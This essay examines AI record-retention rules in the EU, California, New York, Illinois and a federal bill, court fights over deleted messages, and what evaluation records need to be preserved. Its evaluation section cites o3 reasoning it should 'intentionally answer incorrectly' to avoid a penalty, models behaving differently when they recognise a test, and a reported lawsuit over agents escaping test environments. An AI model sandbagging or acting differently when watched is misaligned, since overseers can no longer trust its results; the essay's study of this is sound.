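| Illinois SB 315 | The unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | State officials, in redacted form | A summary and the redacted report |
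| Illinois SB 315 | Text that the developer redacted from published documents | 5 years | The company's auditor | The redacted document |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Outside assessors' reports on the largest developers, with supporting materials | At least 5 years after the assessment | The Commerce Department and the attorney general | A summary and the redacted report |

How long a developer must keep records depends on both the length of the retention period and when it starts. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2028 and withdraws it at the end of 2030. The EU code would require it to keep its evaluation results until at least January 2038. Under New York's original rule, it would have had to keep its test records until the end of 2035. California's five-year requirement would cover only the redacted passages. It would end in January 2033 if the period starts on the day of publication,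 but the law does not specify a starting date.

### Key decisions in the EU code

The EU code's ten-year retention period starts when a company puts a model on the market, so it never starts for a model that the company shelves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or uses only internally.

The code also requires companies to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for relying on a particular method, but it sets no retention period for either. Companies don't have to collect this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A company could therefore reconstruct its reasons years later from whatever messages and memories remain.

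Samwald and colleagues warn in their preamble that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and conclude that companies should document it in advance. The same reasoning applies to the decision to release a model, which may look routine until someone is harmed.

### Redacted text and omitted text

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years.

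SB 53's retention duty covers only text that a company removes from a document it publishes. If a company writes a short summary that leaves out an alarming result, it has redacted nothing, so the law does not require it to keep the result. The law also sets no retention period for the full assessment, the scores or the transcripts. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would usually need the underlying results to prove that a summary was misleading.

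California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' own use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries and all reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law indefinitely. Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

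### How New York dropped its test records

The formula of deployment plus five years comes from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to keep their safety protocols and test results for as long as a model was available, plus five years. Newsom's main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The formula improves on a fixed period because a company cannot delete its test results while customers are still using the model.

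New York's legislature reused the clause almost word for word in the RAISE Act, which required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" before deploying a frontier model. Replicating an AI evaluation takes more than a good description, but none of the later state laws requires even a good description.

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on 19 December 2025, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. Legislators took up the new version on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, and it became law in March. The new version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it.

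| | Text approved in December 2025 | Text that applies from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Enough detail for others to replicate the tests, kept for deployment plus 5 years | No requirement |
| Company's safety policy | Unredacted copy with dated changes, kept for deployment plus 5 years | Only the redacted passages, kept for 5 years |
| State access to the policy | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No such right |
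| Models that staff use internally | Most uses counted as deployment | Not deployment, but the state receives confidential summaries |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million, for any breach of these duties | $1 million, then $3 million, for listed breaches |

The fines in the new version apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety policy. They do not explicitly cover deleting redacted text too early, although a court might decide that a redacted document does not comply with the law if the original no longer exists. By contrast, an auditor who wilfully destroys working papers can go to prison under Sarbanes-Oxley.

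The change does give the public more information when a model comes out. The 2025 text required developers to publish a safety protocol, and the new version also requires a report with each new model, including a summary of the company's risk assessments and their results. But anyone who wants to check that summary ten years later will probably find fewer records than the 2025 text would have preserved.

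Hochul justified the rewrite as a matter of consistency, saying the law built on California's framework and gave the two states a common benchmark while the federal government failed to act. The texts fit that explanation, since both states require a developer to "retain the unredacted information for five years" and SB 53 has no clause on test records. But New York could have kept its clause without losing that consistency, because a company can easily meet California's rules and also keep its test results. Illinois later followed the same model and added audits.

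In the new version, the legislature finds that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. This supports requiring standard reports and, if anything, strengthens the case for keeping the evidence behind them.

AI companies and their investors had lobbied hard against the original bill. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, chose as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored the act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. The newsletter Transformer reported in December that Hochul had proposed replacing almost the whole bill with California's text. Powerful people evidently wanted a weaker act, but this doesn't show that anyone objected to the test records in particular.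 Companies might have disliked the clause because it would have given plaintiffs good evidence, or it might have been dropped along with everything else that California's law did not contain.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that the act leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developers' discretion. If no outsider takes part in a test, losing its records is more serious because the developer's files are the only evidence of what happened.

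### Audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks, including its own published framework. The auditor's report must explain any serious departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

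The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. Because an audit covers the whole company, not one model, this could mean for as long as the company has any frontier model deployed. A developer that stays in business might then have to keep every audit report for decades.

It is less clear who could read the unredacted report. The act lets the state's emergency management agency and attorney general see the report on request, but only with redactions. They might get the full version another way, such as through a lawsuit, and the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests.

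The auditor's own papers have even less protection. The Illinois General Assembly required developers to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but allowed developers to stop them from copying, keeping or removing anything, and to restrict their note-taking. It set no retention period for the auditor's working papers. An Illinois auditor could therefore legally finish an audit with almost no evidence to support the report. The restrictions protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but the developer could instead protect these by keeping the auditor's papers in a sealed file on its own premises.

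As in New York, the fines cover failures to publish, report or follow the company's framework, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the penalties does not list failure to keep records. The firm's advice to developers includes finding an auditor and reviewing whistleblower policies, but does not cover record retention.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In late August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to consider the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language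 to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The bill would go further on records than the state laws do. It would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The company and the assessor would each have to keep an unredacted copy of every report and its supporting materials for at least five years, so one copy should survive if the other is lost. The Commerce Department and the attorney general could read these records on request.

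This part of the bill has two weaknesses. It covers materials "supporting the report", which a company could interpret as excluding evidence against the report's conclusions. The SEC's rule for auditors explicitly includes such contrary documents. The same section also leaves record-keeping off its list of duties that carry a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The bill would also require a developer that redacts a safety framework, audit report or transparency report before publishing it to send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department. Federal agencies cannot lawfully destroy their records without the National Archives' approval, so the department's copy might outlast the company's. Officials who thought a redaction in an outside assessor's report went too far could ask the department to review it, and the department would have to decide within 30 days.

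The U.S. House of Representatives bill would still exempt the assessors' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act once the department receives them, and the exemption has no end date. A researcher could read the redacted version within weeks of the assessment, but the bill sets no date for releasing the rest to the public.

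## AI company records that came out in court, and messages that were deleted

Retention laws let AI developers delete most of their internal records within a few years. A lawsuit can stop the deletion and make some of the records public while the people who wrote them are still in charge, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did in 2026. The risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to use disappearing messages.

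### How a lawsuit preserves and exposes records

Discovery, the process that opened the tobacco companies' files, has limits in American federal courts. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas summarised them in an *Order* (2026) in a suit between Musk's companies and OpenAI. A document must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the effort of finding it must be proportionate to what is at stake. Confidential legal advice is exempt. A side that refuses a request must justify the refusal, and a judge can overrule it.

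A company must start preserving relevant records as soon as it knows, or should know, that a lawsuit is likely. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. The company tells the staff concerned and switches off automatic deletion for their accounts. The hold covers only records relevant to the expected suit, and the company can usually go back to deleting them once the case is over.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic records it should have kept. A judge can act only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to save the records and they can't be recovered from somewhere else, such as a recipient's phone. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company, only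 with proof that the company meant to keep the information out of the lawsuit.

Companies can mark the documents they hand over in a lawsuit as confidential, and most stay closed unless someone files them with the court or uses them at trial. A settlement can also end a case before that happens. In September 2026 Musk's companies X and SpaceXAI dropped their antitrust claims against Apple without giving a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The court ruled that OpenAI, which was still a defendant, could not read the settlement, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

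### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He also sued Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists partial depositions (sworn interviews before trial) from most of the main figures, including Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned.

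Before the dismissal, Sutskever sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified that he sent it as a self-deleting email because he was afraid it would leak. The memo survived and became an exhibit. Self-deleting messages can therefore protect employees who criticise their bosses as well as bosses who want no record.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April. KTVU's *Live updates* describe evidence from Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. In March, a judge in another case had already ordered OpenAI to give the journal to the authors and publishers suing it over copyright, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

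### The GPT-4 test in India

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models ahead of release, had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk. She objected because she thought the company needed a process that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful.

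Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the incident to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, then confirmed after publication that they had. Campbell's testimony added a second former employee's account, this one under oath. A dated log of deployments and approvals would have settled the matter before Microsoft issued its denial.

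The journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the skipped review only when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three disputed features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the approval records and found approval for only one.

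Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, about this alleged conduct. Schizer replied that a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Schizer had been told to assume these facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

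OpenAI disputed the broader account of its conduct. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and OpenAI director, testified that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he did not see the Indian test or Altman's dismissal first-hand. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings".

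On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed him two or three years, depending on the claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Because the claims were dismissed as late, neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled anyone about safety reviews. Musk said he would appeal.

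### Safety records that stayed out of court

Musk's remaining claims were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a model's test scores would have done little to prove either. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Nadella was on the stand for two and a half hours, and Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that much of his testimony concerned the weekend of Altman's dismissal.

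Press accounts of the trial describe emails, text messages, diary entries and recollections. They mention no minutes from the Deployment Safety Board, no test results for the model that Microsoft used in India, and no written reason for going ahead without a review. Researchers can't tell from this coverage what the board would have found, or who at either company knew that it had not yet reviewed the model.

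The court also refused a request by Musk's companies X and xAI, in their suit with OpenAI, to have OpenAI search the files of Jan Leike, who had led its alignment research until 2024. OpenAI had called the request a "fishing expedition". The court refused because Leike had not worked on the Apple project at issue and had left around the time of the deal, 9to5Mac reported.

Judge Ray also refused to make Apple hand over all its documents about staff use of AI, but he ordered it to produce its policies on that use. X and xAI had argued that Apple praised ChatGPT's safety in public while restricting its own employees' use of it. Ray thought Apple could sincerely believe that ChatGPT was the safest chatbot and still want precautions.

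These rulings make sense in an antitrust case, but they also mean that a company's safety files are likely to reach a court only when someone sues over safety. California's November 2026 suit over OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments should require the company to preserve its files on those incidents, but it gives OpenAI no reason to keep records of unrelated models.

### Google's 24-hour chats

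For years, Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google kept this setting for staff under a litigation hold and let each of them decide what to save. It changed the practice in February 2023, after its opponents in court complained. Three federal judges have since ruled on the lost chats.

| Case | Judge | View of the deletions | Consequence |
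|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games' suit over Google's app store | James Donato, March 2023 | Google intended to keep the chats out of the litigation | Google had to pay some legal costs, and jurors could infer that the chats were unfavourable |
| US government's suit over search | Amit Mehta, August 2024 | Google went to surprising lengths to avoid a paper trail | No penalty, because it would not have changed the result |
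| US government's suit over advertising | Leonie Brinkema, April 2025 | "Systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence | No penalty, because the surviving evidence already proved the government's main claims |

The jury found against Google in the Epic case in December 2023, but nobody knows how much the missing chats influenced the verdict. Allowing jurors to infer that missing messages were unfavorable can compensate the opposing party in court, but later readers still won't know what the messages contained.

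Mehta warned that Google might not avoid sanctions next time. He also described how Google trained its staff to avoid terms such as "market share" in writing, and how employees copied lawyers into ordinary emails to make them look privileged. Rules against deleting records would not have addressed either habit, since both shaped the records before anyone had to preserve them.

### xAI and the one-week messages

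Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot Grok. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) filed a brief accusing xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of documents. Its main evidence was a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025 and now works for OpenAI.

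He said that xAI's senior leaders did business almost entirely on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. As soon as he was hired, an investor close to Musk told him to use it too. Musk later steered staff to XChat, his own platform's messaging service. He and Musk discussed strategy, finances and Grok's performance against its rivals, and Musk set their messages to disappear within a week.

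According to the declaration, executives made messages disappear faster when the subject was more sensitive. If that is true, the practice would damage the record more than a uniform one-week limit, because the most important messages would be deleted first. The finance chief also could not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk already had another lawsuit pending against OpenAI.

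His account has weaknesses. He now works for the company that benefits from it. He knows first-hand how long his messages with Musk lasted, but he is inferring why Musk chose those settings. He ran finance, and his declaration doesn't cover how xAI's safety researchers communicated. On the other hand, Musk has publicly promoted XChat's vanishing messages, and in 2022 a Delaware judge concluded that people around Musk had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete during Twitter's lawsuit against him.

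xAI's answer is known mainly through OpenAI's brief. OpenAI had formally asked X and xAI to admit that their executives used disappearing messages for matters relevant to the case. They first objected that the question was irrelevant. On 31 December they denied it, on the ground that they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody would be aware of messages that no longer existed, and that the companies had not shown that they had asked their executives. In April X made its own complaint, accusing OpenAI of persistently evading discovery, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

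OpenAI asked the court to ban disappearing messages for business at X and xAI, appoint a neutral forensic inspector and consider penalties later. On 13 May Judge Ray ordered the companies to search Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts, and to finish handing over his text messages and XChats by 3 June. The companies' lawyers had told the judge they were still working on the messages, so some XChats had apparently survived.

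OpenAI complained on 29 May that it had received ten emails written by Musk, two text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages, MLex (2026) reported. X replied that Musk was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026).

Judge Mark Pittman upheld Ray's order in early June. He noted that xAI's finance chief had sent company updates to Musk's SpaceX address, as 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* reports. An archive that collected only from xAI's servers would have missed those updates if the sender's copies were gone.

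Neither judge's order decided whether xAI had destroyed evidence. Law360's list of developments in the case up to May includes no ruling on that accusation.

### Apple's accusation against OpenAI

On 31 August 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI made a similar accusation against xAI, Apple told the court that OpenAI was destroying evidence. Apple had sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July, alleging that they stole trade secrets about hardware. One of the employees was Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer who had joined OpenAI in January.

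Apple relied on a company MacBook that Liu had kept after leaving. Apple's lawyers said it showed that Liu had sent an OpenAI colleague instructions for destroying evidence and that the colleague had agreed to follow them, according to *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026). If so, this would be a deliberate act by two employees. Apple did not allege a company-wide messaging habit like the one OpenAI described at xAI. Rule 37(e) would still require proof that the records were lost.

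In a brief filed the same day, OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". It argued that Liu had opened Apple's files to help former colleagues who were still asking him questions, and that the files were unrelated to his new job. OpenAI had already published some of his messages with those colleagues on its website, according to Claims Journal's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). The messages support its account of why Liu still had access, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and they don't address the claim about instructions to destroy evidence.

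On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule and allowed Apple to question three individuals and company representatives under oath. He called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) stresses that he did not rule on whether Apple's allegations are true. The defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), and the trial is due in July 2027.

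### ChatGPT users' conversations

A duty to preserve records can also be too broad. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order came in the copyright cases that the *New York Times* and others had brought in New York. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete the evidence.

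The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, though not the versions for large businesses and universities. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy promises to people who had no part in the lawsuit. One user who tried to join the case called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected his request, saying her order only required a company to keep data for a lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said it would store the conversations separately, where only a small legal and security team could open them.

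In October Wang approved an agreement that let OpenAI resume normal deletion, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving conversations from accounts that the news organisations flagged. Many people who had deleted conversations that summer therefore had no assurance of when OpenAI would erase them.

The dispute then moved from keeping conversations to handing them over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In March Wang added two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million, and told both sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy. Removing names and email addresses does not always hide who wrote a conversation, because people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives in the text.

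An archive of risk assessments would need far fewer user conversations than a copyright case. But the file on a serious incident might depend on one user's messages, which that user would not have agreed to release.

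## What must be kept for an AI evaluation to be checked years later

A court has to work with whatever records a company kept. For an AI evaluation, that may be little more than a published score, which is nearly useless on its own to someone checking the evaluation years later.

Suppose a developer reports in 2026 that a model failed a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected network without help. Years later, a researcher opens the file and finds 0 successes in 20 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the model's true success rate was p, the chance of 20 straight failures was (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent. The researcher can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below 14 per cent. At a 14 per cent success rate, an attacker using the model would have a 78 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten tries.

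With no successes in 200 attempts, the upper limit would be 1.5 per cent, and with none in 5,000 it would be 0.06 per cent. The calculation assumes that the model really tried each time. If it refused to start on eight of 20 attempts, only 12 count, and the limit rises to 22 per cent.

### The contents of a usable record

| What to keep | What a later reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which model took the test |
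| All prompts, including hidden instructions | Whether the task was clear |
| Tools, test software, and limits on time or text | Whether the model failed or ran out of room |
| Number of attempts, including any thrown out | How much the score proves |
| Full transcripts, with the model's written reasoning | Whether it tried, refused or cheated |
| Grading rules and the grader's decision on each attempt | Whether a success counted as a failure |
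| Which safeguards were on | Whether the model was unable or blocked |
| Signs that the model knew it was being tested | Whether it would act the same way in real use |

New York's repealed clause on replicating tests would have required much of this list. Researchers who read transcripts have found errors that were not visible in the scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports unexpectedly low scores on 40 hacking challenges, each run ten times. In some low-scoring transcripts, the model had declined steps it called "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, and the scoring counted these attempts as failures. A later search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that used other words.

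Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which AI systems act as an airline's customer service staff. They had AI graders read the transcripts, checked the results by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of them, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. They also cite a transcript in which OpenAI's model o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and reasoned that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly", which would look like an ordinary failure in a file of scores.

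A result also means little unless the file shows which safeguards were on. A model might fail a task because a filter blocked it, leaving the ability available to anyone who gets around the filter. A test with every safeguard removed can instead overstate the danger to the public. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that companies rarely test both versions, and argues that either result alone can mislead.

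The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. Developers usually have another AI model search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored the models' answers and their reasoning separately, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. A file without the reasoning would therefore leave out some signs that a model recognised the test. The file should also include error messages. Dubois and colleagues note that in one test of harmful behaviour, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

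A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make fewer remarks about being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. How much this matters in general is unsettled. *A Model Organism* also cites an experiment on openly available models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had little effect on the answers.

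### Rereading and rerunning

Old transcripts show what the original testers saw, so rereading them can expose a grading mistake or a broken tool. But someone has to run the model again to find out what it would have done with better tools or 5,000 more attempts.

Rerunning an evaluation requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), software that can still run them, the test's own tools, and any filters that were on at the time. If an AI model graded the answers, that model is needed too. Model outputs are normally partly random, so a rerun would not reproduce the old transcripts, and researchers would have to compare success rates instead.

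A company's hosted version of a model is a poor substitute for an archived copy, because the company can change it without telling anyone, as *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) points out. The company can also stop supporting settings used in the original evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

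### What developers promise about retired models

Anthropic promised on 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model its own staff use significantly from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcripts with a report. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

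The promise would be a good start for an archive, but it has gaps. It would not cover a model that a company shelved before much internal use. It covers weights and a report, but not the test software or filters needed to rerun the evaluation. It would also lapse if the company closed, and a failing company's old decisions may be the ones that most need examining.

Since then, Anthropic has retired eight models on its own platforms, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release. It has kept one of them, Claude Opus 3, available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every model, because its costs rise with each model it keeps running. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

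OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept offering it to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Campaigners have tried to save the model ever since. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. OpenAI may well be keeping the weights, but it has made no public commitment to do so.

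In an essay on LessWrong, Vale warns that retired models available only through a company's servers are disappearing from research, and that accountability suffers. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers, and 78 per cent were of closed commercial models. In 42 per cent of cases, the company had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The count leaves out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which nobody could rerun with confidence. Wolfrath and colleagues searched the abstracts with a version of GPT-4o, so their own study will be harder to repeat once OpenAI withdraws it.

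Some researchers recommend using models with published weights where results must last, and archiving the weights alongside the paper. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) likewise treats the choice between open and closed models as a critical methodological decision. That advice works for a hospital study, where another model might be suitable. But someone checking a developer's risk assessment needs the exact model the developer assessed, and frontier models are usually closed.

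### Storage is the cheap part

A large evaluation might involve 5,000 attempts of 200,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. A token is a fragment of text averaging about four characters of English, so a billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens in each of their 400 attempts, also a billion at most. Images and copies of the test computers would take more space.

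A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly the capacity of an ordinary portable hard drive. Running the model costs far more, because it needs enough AI chips to hold all the weights in fast memory. A developer could therefore keep every model it has tested for very little money and run one only when a researcher has a good reason.

Sorting the transcripts takes more work than storing them. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. AI graders can do most of the reading, though critics object that using them brings back the errors that transcripts were supposed to catch. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, and they recommend checking the graders against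 human judgements. Later readers will probably have better graders, so an archive should keep the raw transcripts as well as today's labels.

Security is a larger expense. A thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so every extra copy must be guarded. Transcripts of a successful attack can also teach someone how to repeat it, so an archive of recent transcripts would need something like the secure site where outside groups assess OpenAI's models.

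Transcripts of real work can contain people's names, messages and medical details. Dubois and colleagues advise filtering out personal information when preparing logs for analysis. Filtering the only copy would destroy evidence, so a custodian would have to keep a sealed original and make a filtered copy for readers.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A company can use the code to prove years later that it has not altered a file, without showing the file to anyone in the meantime.

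1. The company finishes the file, such as the transcripts and scores from an evaluation.
2. It generates a long random value and adds it to the file.
3. It runs both through the hash function and publishes the resulting code, with the date, somewhere it can't edit later.
4. It stores the file and the random value.
5. When the file opens, the company publishes both, and anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the old one.

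The random value stops people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file held only the sentence "The model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts", an outsider could compute the codes for all 21 possible results and see which one matched. With it, there are too many combinations to try. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that cryptographers call this property "hiding", and use "binding" to mean that no one can open one code as two different files. The company could also open the file to a regulator long before the public sees it, a use that *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes.

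The code has to be kept outside the company's control. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log that accepts new entries but makes it obvious if anyone changes or removes an old one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for records of AI agents' work, but acknowledges that a trusted timestamping service could do a similar job.

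A developer can also publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes for companies that sell access to a model. A researcher who received the model in 2036 could then check that its weights were the same. Committing to a test plan before the test would settle later arguments about whether anyone had changed the criteria. The two sides of the Study 329 dispute had no such commitment to refer to.

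A company can still delete the file or lose the random value, after which nobody can check the code against the file. The published code would at least show that something had existed, which is more than historians had for the CIA's missing files on Iran. A dishonest company could also commit to two files, one flattering and one not, and later open only the one it preferred. Numbering the codes and making the company account for every one would reveal this. If staff leave out the bad results before step 1, a hash commitment will show only that the misleading file hasn't changed since.

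### Records that AI systems write

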